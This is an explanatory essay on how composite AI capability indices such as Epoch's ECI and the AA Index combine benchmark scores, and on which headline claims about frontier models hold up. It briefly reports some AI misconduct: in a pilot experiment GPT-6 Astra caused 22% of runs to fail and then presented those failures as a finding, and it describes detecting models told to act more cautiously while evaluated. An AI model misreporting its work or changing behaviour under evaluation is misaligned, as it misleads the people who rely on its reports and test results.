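Epoch could show the conflict by publishing the sum of squared misfits beside each ECI. It could also widen the interval, as physicists often do when they average measurements that disagree. They usually divide the sum of squared misfits by its degrees of freedom, then multiply the error by the square root of the result. Here that factor is √7.6, or about 2.8, which would widen the interval to about ±8. With only two benchmarks, the factor is very uncertain.

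### Where the ECI's method predicted badly

Ho and colleagues compared predicted and actual scores using an earlier version of the method, which fitted the same curve by least squares. The predictions explained an average of 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% on those with more than 25.

Some of the worst predictions followed a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests work with images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimised more for code and Google DeepMind more for multimodal tasks. The second component showed the same kind of contrast across all models.

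Random errors would not keep favouring one developer's models on the same benchmark. Different test settings probably do not explain the SWE-bench Verified results either, because Epoch ran that benchmark itself with a consistent setup. The setup could still suit some developers' models better than others.

A table of 2025 scores from Epoch AI contains another large misfit. Four general-purpose models from September 2023, with ECIs between 112 and 114, scored from 54% to 63% on the word problems in GSM8K. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a coding model released a year later, had an ECI of 113.6 and scored 84%. If the noise level on GSM8K is 0.1, its misfit is about +2.6, the same as in the worked example. The other sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder also did unusually well for their ECIs.

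Other gaps look large but are unremarkable. On FrontierMath, o4-mini at medium effort scored 19% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10%, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro has the higher ECI (146.2, compared with 141.9 for o4-mini). If the expected score for both is about 14% and the noise level is again 0.1, each result is within one standard deviation of that score.

### Person fit in language models

Researchers have begun to apply person fit to language models' answers to individual questions. In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 71 models on medical questions in 11 topics and calculated a version of lz for each model in each topic. They flagged values below −1.96, which occurred at every level of ability but were most common among weak models, especially those that had answered several very hard questions correctly.

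Luo and colleagues attribute this to models responding to the format of a question more than to its difficulty. Guessing is a simpler explanation, because the questions were multiple-choice and the formula did not account for lucky guesses. It therefore treated a weak model's correct answer to a very hard question as almost impossible. This is why Meijer and Tendeiro (2012), in *The Use of the lz and lz\* Person-Fit Statistics*, advise testers to check that the formula suits the test before using it to judge individuals.

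In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) calculated lz for 171 models on HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. They set the cut-off to flag the lowest 10% rather than relying on a theoretical one. They then told some models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible.

The lz statistic detected 90% of the altered runs when the instruction applied only to one category of harm, and 97% when it applied only to requests containing a trigger phrase. It detected only 35% when the model was more cautious on every question, because a uniform change looks like an ordinary model with a different level of ability. Comparing the new ability estimate with an earlier one detected 84% of these cases.

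The ECI has a similar limitation. If a developer's training raises a model's scores on all benchmarks without making it more useful in practice, the model will fit the scale perfectly and have a higher ECI. Because the ECI uses only a model's overall score on each benchmark, it also cannot detect an improbable pattern of answers within a benchmark.

### Specialisation, contamination or test settings

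A large misfit may mean that the model is a specialist, that its training data included some of the test questions, or that different testers ran it with different settings. Each explanation predicts something that the others do not.

| Explanation | What should happen | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Specialisation | The advantage extends to new tests in the same field | Use a benchmark published after the model's release |
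| Contamination | The advantage shrinks when the wording changes | Compare original questions with paraphrased ones |
| Test settings | The misfit disappears under uniform conditions | Have one tester rerun every benchmark |

**Test settings** can produce large misfits. In Epoch's 2025 data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% on a set of competition mathematics problems without extended thinking and 78% with it. Epoch lists the two settings separately, with ECIs of 138.1 and 142.5. But Ho and colleagues note that outside sources generally do not test all models the same way. If one leaderboard allowed extended thinking and another did not, the difference in scores could exceed the 26-point miss on WeirdML in the worked example.

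**Contamination** usually has a smaller effect. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared 47 open models' accuracy on original and paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. Xiao and Cheng first tested the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. After adjustment for a clean model's results, those models scored about 19 points higher on the original wording. Models trained only on legitimate practice questions showed no such advantage.

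A second check confirmed unusual contamination in only 3 of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark among the 47 public models. Ranking the models on paraphrased questions gave almost the same order as ranking them on the originals, with a correlation of 0.997. The largest effect was 16 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K. Contamination may therefore explain part of Qwen2.5-Coder's 26-point advantage on GSM8K, but to explain all of it, the effect would have to be larger than any Xiao and Cheng found. The models they tested are several generations old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

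Contamination that affects all models equally would not appear as misfit, because the ECI would rate the benchmark as easier. Ho and colleagues looked for a broader effect by comparing benchmarks on which leading developers report results with other benchmarks. Models appeared more capable on the first group by two or three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant.

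**Specialisation** is the best explanation when successive models from one developer have the same strength across related benchmarks, as Claude models do in coding. It is the only one of the three explanations in which all the conflicting scores are accurate.

What the tester should do with the total depends on why the subscores disagree. If the settings differed, the tester should rerun the benchmarks and recalculate the ECI. If the model in the worked example had trained on WeirdML's questions, the tester should drop that score, which would leave an estimate of about 140. If the model is a specialist, the tester should keep both scores. Smith's first option is then the most informative, because it gives 156 for one kind of work and 140 for the other instead of 142.6 for both. Epoch already does this with domain-specific ECIs in fields that have enough benchmarks.

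## When strengths are allowed to make up for weaknesses

A publisher who wants one total for a specialist model must decide how far the model's high scores should offset its low ones. In a formative composite such as the AA Index, disagreement among the subscores is not a fault. The total is useful to a buyer who would accept the trade-offs built into it. Its ranking is trustworthy if other reasonable weights produce a similar order.

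A plain average lets strengths fully make up for weaknesses. If four categories count equally, a model that loses 10 points in science and gains 10 in coding keeps the same average. The standard guide to such choices is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2008. It explains that the weights in an average act more as exchange rates between categories than as measures of importance. If a publisher gives coding twice the weight of science, a one-point gain in coding offsets a two-point loss in science.

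The handbook compares two countries, one that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another that scores 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6. The geometric mean, which for four scores is the fourth root of their product, is 2.1 for the first country and 6 for the second. With the geometric mean, high scores only partly make up for low ones, and a country can raise its result most easily by improving its weakest area.

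### The Human Development Index

In 2010, the United Nations Development Programme changed how it calculates the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by health, education and income. It replaced the arithmetic mean of the three scores with the geometric mean so that a high income could no longer fully offset poor health or schooling. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 would fall from 0.60 to 0.55, while a country with 0.6 in all three would stay at 0.60.

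Under the new formula, a gain in one score can still offset a loss in another, but the size of the gain needed now depends on the country. A 1% rise in any of the three scores has the same effect on the total, so a small absolute gain matters more where a score is low. The economist Martin Ravallion objected that this made an extra year of life worth far less income in poor countries than in rich ones. A poor country's income score is so low that a slight rise in it can offset a substantial loss of life expectancy.

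### One profile under different rules

Mistral Large 4's four category scores (40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7) show how much the choice of rule can matter. The table compares Mistral Large 4 with an invented model that scores 24 in every category.

| Rule | Mistral Large 4 | Even model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 26.05 | 24 |
| Average with 40% on Knowledge Work, its best category | 29.0 | 24 |
| Average with 40% on Science, its worst category | 23.4 | 24 |
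| Geometric mean | 23.7 | 24 |
| Harmonic mean (4 divided by the sum of 1/score) | 21.5 | 24 |
| Lowest score | 13.0 | 24 |

Moving from equal weights to 40% on Science lowers the total slightly more than switching to the geometric mean does. Either change would put the even model ahead.

The OECD handbook recommends varying such choices systematically and reporting how the ranks change. If each category must count for at least 10%, and all sets of weights that meet this condition are equally likely, Mistral Large 4 beats the even model under 74% of them. A publisher could fairly say that its lead depends on the weights.

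Real uses can justify much larger changes. Five of the six professional indices in Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* leave out the coding and science evaluations, which are Mistral Large 4's two weakest categories. Its other two category scores average 36.2, which is a better starting point for a law firm than 26, although the legal index also weights the individual evaluations differently.

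A geometric mean depends on where each scale has its zero. The AA-Briefcase formula turns Elo ratings of 600 and 1200 into 0.05 and 0.35. If it did not first subtract 500, they would be 0.30 and 0.60. The gap is 0.30 in both cases, so a plain average would rank the models the same way. A geometric mean uses the ratio between the scores, which would fall from 7 to 2.

Zeros cause a related problem. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026) scores organisations on how efficiently they use AI by taking the geometric mean of three measures, each rescaled so that the worst organisation gets 0 and the best gets 1. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so the method replaces zeros with one-billionth. An organisation that comes last on one measure, even by a tiny margin, can still score at most 0.001 overall. The Human Development Index largely avoids this by using fixed minimums, such as a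 life expectancy of 20 years, instead of the worst current result.

### An AGI score with a zero in it

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) proposes a percentage score for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten abilities, each weighted at 10%, taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human intelligence behind most modern IQ tests.

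| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| **Average** | **27%** | **57%** |

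The score caps each ability at 100%, so superhuman mathematics cannot make up for poor memory. But a system that learned nothing from one day to the next could still score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example, compare the deficit to amnesia, and recommend publishing the subscores with the total. They also accept that other weights could be reasonable.

Whether a strength makes up for a weakness is partly an empirical question. Developers compensate for missing long-term memory by giving models very long inputs, such as an entire codebase, and for unreliable recall by adding a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long inputs take a lot of computation and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Good working memory may therefore be an adequate substitute for long-term storage on a task that takes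 an hour, but not on one that takes a month. For the longer task, an average that lets a point of one offset a point of the other will be misleading.

These scores are also old. The website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relies on the original table.

### Replacing the average with stricter means

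Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that an average should not hide a missing ability, and replaces it with a family of means:

score(*p*) = (average of each ability score raised to the power *p*)^(1/*p*)

The generalized mean with exponent *p* is the plain average at *p* = 1 and the harmonic mean at *p* = −1. It becomes the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and approaches the lowest score as *p* falls towards minus infinity. Fourati averages the generalized mean over values of *p* from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. The 58% is one point above GPT-5's published total.

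The drop from the plain average to the stricter score depends heavily on how the formula treats GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage. If the zero stays, the geometric mean is 0. Fourati replaces the zero with one-millionth of the full score, which gives a geometric mean of about 15% on the published profile. Replacing the zero with 1% would give 39% and raise the combined score from about 23% to 36%. No memory test is precise enough to distinguish a true score of one-millionth from one of 1%, so much of the drop comes from an arbitrary constant.

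The same sensitivity exaggerates progress. If GPT-5's memory storage rose from 0% to 30%, its plain average would rise by 3 points, while its geometric mean would rise from about 15% to 54%. Fourati concedes that the strictest means are "excessively punitive", so the proposal averages over a range of means, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Fourati also notes that versions of GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which is closer to GPT-5's 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because percentages on two tests of different difficulty need not match. A stronger argument is that some abilities limit others. For instance, research on people suggests that poor working memory holds back reasoning. But the broader finding that people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others does not show that a single weakness blocks everything else.

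A second example in the paper has no zeros and shows the effect on a ranking. It uses 17 benchmark results for four models from Google's 2025 evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro. The means below are calculated from those results.

| Model | Plain average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.9 | 67.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.2 | 39.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2 | 36.2 |

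Gemini 3 Pro ranks first under both rules, but GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 swap places because of one benchmark. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can navigate a computer screen, GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.2%. Without that benchmark, GPT-5.1 ranks above Claude Sonnet 4.5 under both rules. For a buyer who wants a model to operate a computer, the geometric mean reflects a serious weakness in GPT-5.1, but for anyone else its ranking of the two models depends on an irrelevant test.

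A geometric mean also magnifies trivial differences between low scores. On a set of very hard competition problems, GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.6%. That gap counts as much as the gap between 50% and 80%.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, object to averages for another reason. Two models can have the same average even if one fails only trivial tasks and the other fails only the hardest. They propose measuring how success is spread across levels of difficulty, and define generality as 1 divided by that spread. But if a model solves everything up to a certain difficulty, raising that limit widens the spread and lowers its generality score. Doubling the limit would cut the score by almost two-thirds, so the measure cannot rank models without a separate measure of ability.

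### Minimum-score rules

The strictest option is to allow no compensation. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, compares AI systems with a sample of people on ten mental faculties. One of its profiles describes a system that could match almost anyone in the sample on all ten. A stricter version would require the system to match the best person in the sample on every faculty. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly reads the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues as requiring a system to match an educated adult across the whole profile. GPT-5 does not meet that standard, regardless of its average score.

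Using the lowest subscore as the overall score suits a claim that a system has no serious gaps. It is less useful for tracking progress, because the score doesn't move until the weakest part improves. Measurement error also biases it downwards. If a model's true score is 50 in every category and each result has a standard error of 5 points, the lowest of four results will be about 45 on average, and the lowest of ten about 42. Adding more categories therefore makes every model look weaker.

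### Compensation inside a benchmark

Changing how a publisher combines category scores does not change the averages within each category. GPT-5's 60% for auditory processing includes full marks for speech recognition and zero for rhythm, musical judgement and distinguishing the sounds within words. The HARMONY measure checks for this kind of unevenness within a benchmark.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues first sort a benchmark's questions into between 2 and 20 subdomains, grouping questions on which a model's predicted answers are similar. They then calculate:

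closeness of subdomain *i* = exp(−((score on *i* − overall score) / *b*)²)

share of subdomain *i* = (size of *i* × closeness of *i*) / sum of size × closeness over all subdomains

HARMONY = −(sum of share × ln(share)) / ln(number of subdomains)

The result runs from 0 to 1. It is high when many subdomains of similar size have scores near the average, and low when one subdomain dominates. The constant *b* sets how close a score must be to count as near the average. It is about 1.5 times the median distance of the subdomain scores from their median, with a minimum of 2 percentage points.

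Because *b* grows with the spread of the scores, HARMONY measures that spread poorly. Suppose Models A and B, which both averaged 60, earned their scores on four equal subdomains of one benchmark. Model A's scores of 62, 61, 59 and 58 give a HARMONY of 0.97. Model B's scores of 95, 80, 45 and 20 give 0.94, although their range is almost 19 times as wide. Conversely, if a model scored 60% in all four subdomains but one of them contained 85% of the questions, HARMONY would be only 0.42, even though the average would match the score in every subdomain.

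The measure therefore depends on both how balanced the questions are and how even the model's performance is. Uzunoğlu and colleagues intend this because they want to know whether a benchmark supports claims of broad competence, not how large the gaps are. In tests on 36 open models, they found no general link between size and evenness. Larger Qwen and Llama models had lower HARMONY than smaller ones, while larger Gemma and OLMo models had higher HARMONY. During the training of two OLMo models, HARMONY dipped and then rose steadily while accuracy improved only slightly, so a model's profile can change a good deal while its total score stays nearly constant.

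Uzunoğlu and colleagues also removed questions that were too similar to others, to make the subdomains more balanced. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which covers medical research, often by a statistically significant amount. The comparison is not quite even, because they removed up to half the questions from benchmarks with low HARMONY and as few as 5% from those with high HARMONY, and removing more questions would tend to move a score more anyway.

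### Scores that pull in opposite directions

Averages are riskier when models that do well on one part tend to do badly on another. Capability benchmarks nearly always correlate positively, but safety benchmarks may not. Rivera and colleagues examined three tests of when models refuse requests. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward refusing harmful requests, and models' results on the two correlated at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, and its correlations with the other two were −0.77 and −0.67. The average of the three correlations is −0.18.

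When Rivera and colleagues reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores, the average correlation rose to 0.78. The composite also became easier to estimate. The correlation between the full ranking and the ranking from a test of 25 questions chosen to suit each model rose from 0.79 to 0.96.

Reversing the scores makes the composite consistent, but it also changes what a high total means. The table uses four invented models.

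| Model's behaviour | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard | Plain average | Average with OR-Bench-Hard reversed | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 100 |
| Refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 0 | 67 | 100 | 0 |
| Right 65% of the time | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 55 | 65 |
| Answers everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 | 0 | 0 |

The reversed average measures strictness, so the model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. That suits a reflective composite. A buyer who wants a model that is both safe and helpful needs the original scoring direction, in which a higher score on any of the three tests means better behaviour, even though the scores disagree.

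The plain average in the original direction has a different fault. Two of its three parts reward refusal, so a model that refuses everything beats one that makes the right decision 65% of the time. Rivera and colleagues warn that a developer could raise such a total by making a model refuse more requests of every kind, and they recommend scoring each ability separately. If a publisher still wants one number, the geometric mean works well here, because a model that refuses everything is useless, however safe it is.

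### The case for plain averages

Elsewhere, a plain average has practical advantages. Anyone can check it with a calculator or replace the publisher's weights with their own. It also handles subscores of zero without having to replace them with a small positive number.

A plain average is more stable than stricter means, such as the geometric mean, when a model has a low score. For Mistral Large 4, the sampling error of about 3.2 points in Science would move the plain average by 0.8 points and the geometric mean by about 1.5. Low scores on hard, small benchmarks often have the largest errors relative to the scores themselves, and the stricter means give these scores the most influence.

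An equally weighted arithmetic average of four categories also treats every model alike, because one more point in any category adds 0.25. In Mistral Large 4's geometric mean, a point in Science is worth about three times as much as a point in Knowledge Work, and in its harmonic mean nearly ten times. These ratios would differ for a model with different subscores. A publisher using either mean can therefore announce equal weights while in effect weighting the categories differently for each model. *PRISM-VLM* (2026), which uses a harmonic mean to rank small models that work with images and text, defends this as an intended penalty for bottlenecks. Leaderboard readers who see only "equal weights" are unlikely to know about the penalty.

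Across a wide range of models, the choice of mean hardly affects the ranking. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for long documents, ranked 26 models by the harmonic mean of three scores. Switching to the plain or geometric mean gave rankings that correlated with the original at 0.995 or higher, and no model moved more than three places. In *PRISM-VLM*, the correlation with the original ranking stayed at 0.94 or above under the plain mean, the geometric mean, the lowest score and several sets of weights. Removing one component lowered it to 0.89, so the choice of components can matter more than the method of combining them.

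That stability is less reassuring when two models are closely matched but have different strengths, as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed. A publisher can keep the plain average and print the geometric mean beside it. According to *The Token Efficiency Index*, when the two means produce very different rankings, a good average depends on strong parts offsetting a weak one. If a skill is essential to a job, the buyer should first set a minimum score for it and use the average only to choose among the models that meet it.

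## Which headline claims about frontier models would change

Of the five common claims below, only one fails outright, but most of the others support less than readers usually take from them.

| Claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra tops the ECI | Needs qualifying | The lead is within the margin of error, and a rival is ahead in software engineering |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are tied | Stands | The index can't separate them, though their strengths differ |
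| Open-weight models are N months behind | Needs qualifying | N runs from about 2 to 10, depending on the tests |
| The frontier rises by 14 ECI points a year | Stands | Differences between fields have been too small to bend the trend |
| The top model can do the job | Fails | Neither of the two top models met an employer's standard |

### GPT-6 Astra tops the ECI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its ECI of 166 put it first, 2 points above Claude Fable 5.1 and 4 above GPT-5.6 Sol. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, published for Epoch, also gives the domain-specific values. Astra's Math-ECI of 170 was a record, but its SWE-ECI of 164 was below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

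At a rate of 14 ECI points a year, Astra's headline lead in overall score equals about seven weeks of progress. The gap between its own mathematics and software engineering scores is about three times as large, equal to about five months.

The lead is also small compared with the measurement error. In Epoch AI's table of 1 September, compiled just before Astra's release, the 90% intervals of the leading models extend about 3 points either side. Claude Fable 5's runs from 159.3 to 165.8, for example. If the intervals for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are equally wide and their errors are independent, then:

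standard error of each ECI = 3 / 1.645 = 1.8 points

standard error of the difference = √(1.8² + 1.8²) = 2.6 points

A 2-point lead then means a 78% chance that Astra is actually the more capable model. The same calculation gives an 88% chance that Claude Fable 5.1 is better at software engineering, but the true figure is probably lower because a SWE-ECI uses fewer benchmarks than a general ECI. Both rankings are probably correct but still uncertain.

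Each model leads on one of the two indices, so the choice of weights can reverse their order. If a buyer averages the general ECI and the SWE-ECI with a 40% weight on the SWE-ECI, both models score 165.2. With a higher weight on the SWE-ECI, which a software company could easily justify, Claude Fable 5.1 comes first.

Results on other tests of software skill are mixed. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis reported that the two models tied at 53 on its main index and at 62 on its Coding Agent Index, which tests each model inside a coding tool. Astra led 59% to 52% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Compared with its predecessor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra gained 19 points on the Coding Agent Index's version of Terminal-Bench but lost 4 on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark. "Software engineering" is therefore itself a composite, and its parts moved in opposite directions between these two OpenAI models.

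The tie at 53 also depended on the version of the AA Index. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* page listed the model at 61 under version 4.1.1, eighth among 202 entries in its class. Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 66 at its release. When Artificial Analysis changed the tests in September, GPT-6 Astra went from about 5 points behind to tied for first place, although neither model had changed.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and cites scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench. These scores are impressive, but the benchmarks are saturated, so they can't show how far ahead of other models Astra is.

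A fair version of the headline would be that Astra probably had the highest general capability of the models Epoch had rated in September, with a record in mathematics but no lead in software engineering. Lee's title already includes most of this qualification, but readers who see only a ranking miss it.

### Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are tied

Both companies released stronger models in November. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 an ECI of 174, a new record, and then reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched it.

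This claim stands because a tie means only that the difference between the two models' scores is within the margin of error. If each ECI has a margin of 3 points, the difference between two of them has a margin of about 4. One model could be three or four months ahead of the other in general capability and still tie with it on the index.

The two tied models can still have different strengths. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) had already shown that most Claude generations had a SWE-ECI above their general ECI and a Math-ECI below it. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both had a Math-ECI within a point of their general ECI. GPT-6 Astra had the opposite profile in September. If their successors kept these profiles, buyers who need a model for coding should choose a different one from buyers who need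 it for mathematics, despite the equal totals.

The GDPx benchmark does rank the two models. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes 206 tasks in 11 fields where Kan and colleagues expect advanced AI to matter most, such as chip design, law, biology and quantitative trading. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%, but the paper describes GPT-6.2 Astra as bad at software engineering, which fits the earlier pattern.

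The 2.9-point difference is too small to break the tie. If all tasks count equally and each is either passed or failed, it amounts to six tasks. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra might have solved 16 tasks that Claude Fable 5.2 failed, and failed 10 that Claude Fable 5.2 solved. Two equally capable models would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. Results in a single field are even less certain, because 206 tasks across 11 fields is only about 19 per field.

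Some of the low scores on GDPx reflect refusals, because OpenAI and Anthropic run safety filters that block certain requests and the main leaderboard counts a blocked task as a failure. Google's Gemini 4 Neon leads in biology, which Kan and colleagues attribute to more frequent refusals by the OpenAI and Anthropic models. A laboratory choosing a model for biology should count refusals, but someone comparing what the models know about biology should leave those tasks out. Kan and colleagues also publish a second leaderboard, again led by an OpenAI model, that omits the three fields where filters intervene and gives partial credit in law and finance.

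Small differences further down the ranking are equally unreliable. On GDPx, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 10.9% and Gemini 4 Neon 10.1%, a gap of about two tasks, while Artificial Analysis scores Neon slightly higher than Carbon.

### Open-weight models are N months behind

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so governments and companies want to know how soon one will match the best closed models, but published estimates differ widely.

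| Estimate | Basis | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis scores | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General ECI | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

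The last two rows come from *How far behind are open models?*, which used about 110 results from 17 benchmarks. This analysis is older than the other estimates, but it directly compares benchmarks whose questions developers could see with those whose questions they could not. The gap was about four months longer on the hidden questions. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models train more aggressively for benchmarks. If they do, the ECI understates the gap.

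The choice of index can matter as much as the choice of field. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches open-weight models to the earliest closed model with the same AA Index score. The table below does the same with the ECIs in Epoch's September data, using the first closed model to score at least as high.

| Open-weight model | Lag on the AA Index | Lag on the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 2.2 months, behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.6 months, behind GPT-5 |
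| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 3.4 months, behind GPT-5.4 | 6.9 months, behind Gemini 3 Pro |

DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag on the AA Index was the shortest on record for an open-weight model, but its lag on the ECI was almost four times as long. Both indices are meant to summarise general ability, but they combine different tests, and these two models did relatively better on the ones that Artificial Analysis used at the time.

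Measurement error in the ECI also makes it uncertain how many months an open model trails closed ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 90% interval runs from 147.5 to 151.2, less than 4 points. The first closed model to reach the bottom of that interval was OpenAI's o3-pro, 10.5 months earlier, and the first to reach the top was Gemini 3 Pro, 5.2 months earlier. This range doesn't include the uncertainty in the closed models' scores.

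Using points instead of months doesn't avoid the problem. Epoch AI gives the average gap since January 2026 as four months or 8 points, yet 8 points would take about seven months at the frontier's usual pace. The gap in points measures the distance to the current leader, while the gap in months measures the time since the release of a closed model at the same level. The two can disagree because the frontier moves in jumps. When GLM-5.2 came out, it was 10.5 points behind Claude Fable 5, or nine months at the usual pace, although Gemini 3 Pro had reached GLM-5.2's level only seven months before.

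Points from different editions of the index may not be comparable. Epoch AI earlier estimated the gap at three months, or about 7 points, and compared it to the difference between o3 and GPT-5. In the September data, those two models are 3 points apart.

The claim that "open-weight models are three months behind" therefore needs to include at least the name of the index and the field. A company choosing a general office assistant might reasonably use the three-month figure, while a government planning its cyber defences should use the six-to-seven-month one. Even that figure only measures the gap to the leading model, and a model well behind the leader in cybersecurity can still be capable enough to do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes how GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received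 the update.

### The frontier rises by 14 points a year

Epoch AI fitted this trend to the 13 reasoning models that set a new ECI record between September 2024 and June 2026. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem before answering. Among earlier models without this training, the record rose by only 6 points a year.

The record has risen steadily, at just under 15 points a year. It went up by 13.4 points from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by another 12.5 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

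The figure of 14 points a year means nothing by itself, because the size of an ECI point is arbitrary. If Epoch had set GPT-5 at 170 instead of 150, the same progress would be 28 points a year. Epoch says only changes in the slope are informative, so the meaningful finding is that the rate of progress more than doubled.

Differences between fields could affect the trend in three ways:

- **All models improve faster in one field than in another.** This hardly affects the trend, because the fit gives the faster field's benchmarks steeper slopes.
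- **Developers specialise in different fields.** The best general score then falls behind the best score in each field. In September the records were 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and at least 167 in software engineering. If there had been no gap in mathematics two years earlier, its record would have risen by 16 points a year while the general one rose by 14.
- **Epoch changes the mix of benchmarks.** Suppose GPT-6 Astra's ECI depended only on mathematics (170) and software engineering (164). With equal influence, it would be about 167. If software engineering had three-quarters of the influence, it would be 165.5.

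An effect of 1 or 2 points can change which model ranks first, but it can't noticeably change a trend that has risen by more than 25 points in two years. The effect would have to be much larger to do that, for instance if one developer stopped working on mathematics.

A more serious objection is that the whole trend might reflect how people build benchmarks. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it checked: METR's measure of how long a task models can complete, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the ECI. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that researchers write benchmarks in response to what current models can do, so the same flaw could produce the apparent acceleration in both the ECI and METR's measure. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. But nobody has shown that this flaw exists, or that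 it would be large enough to more than double the slope.

Before the November results, Epoch had published a trend-based forecast that the record on 12 November would be 168.0, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is at the very top of that interval. It is about 6 points above the forecast, which looks like five months of extra progress.

Some of that may come from changes to the index. Epoch's ECI for GPT-6 Astra rose from 166 in September to 169 by November. If the change raised all the leading models' scores equally, Claude Fable 5.2 would have scored about 171 on the September scale, only 3 points above the line. One more record at that level would not justify rejecting the old trend. The claim stands, at least until Epoch refits the trend with the new models.

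### The top model can do the job

Employers may assume that the best model on a general index is good enough to do a job. Epoch tested this on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The models had to find the relevant background and use the right tools, as an employee would. Epoch marked the results against a list of requirements it would apply to human work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task to the model.

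Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with 65% each. On every task, Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision.

The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of runs produced nothing. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite being given many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

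*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November on a round with six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores. None met the standard for an employee.

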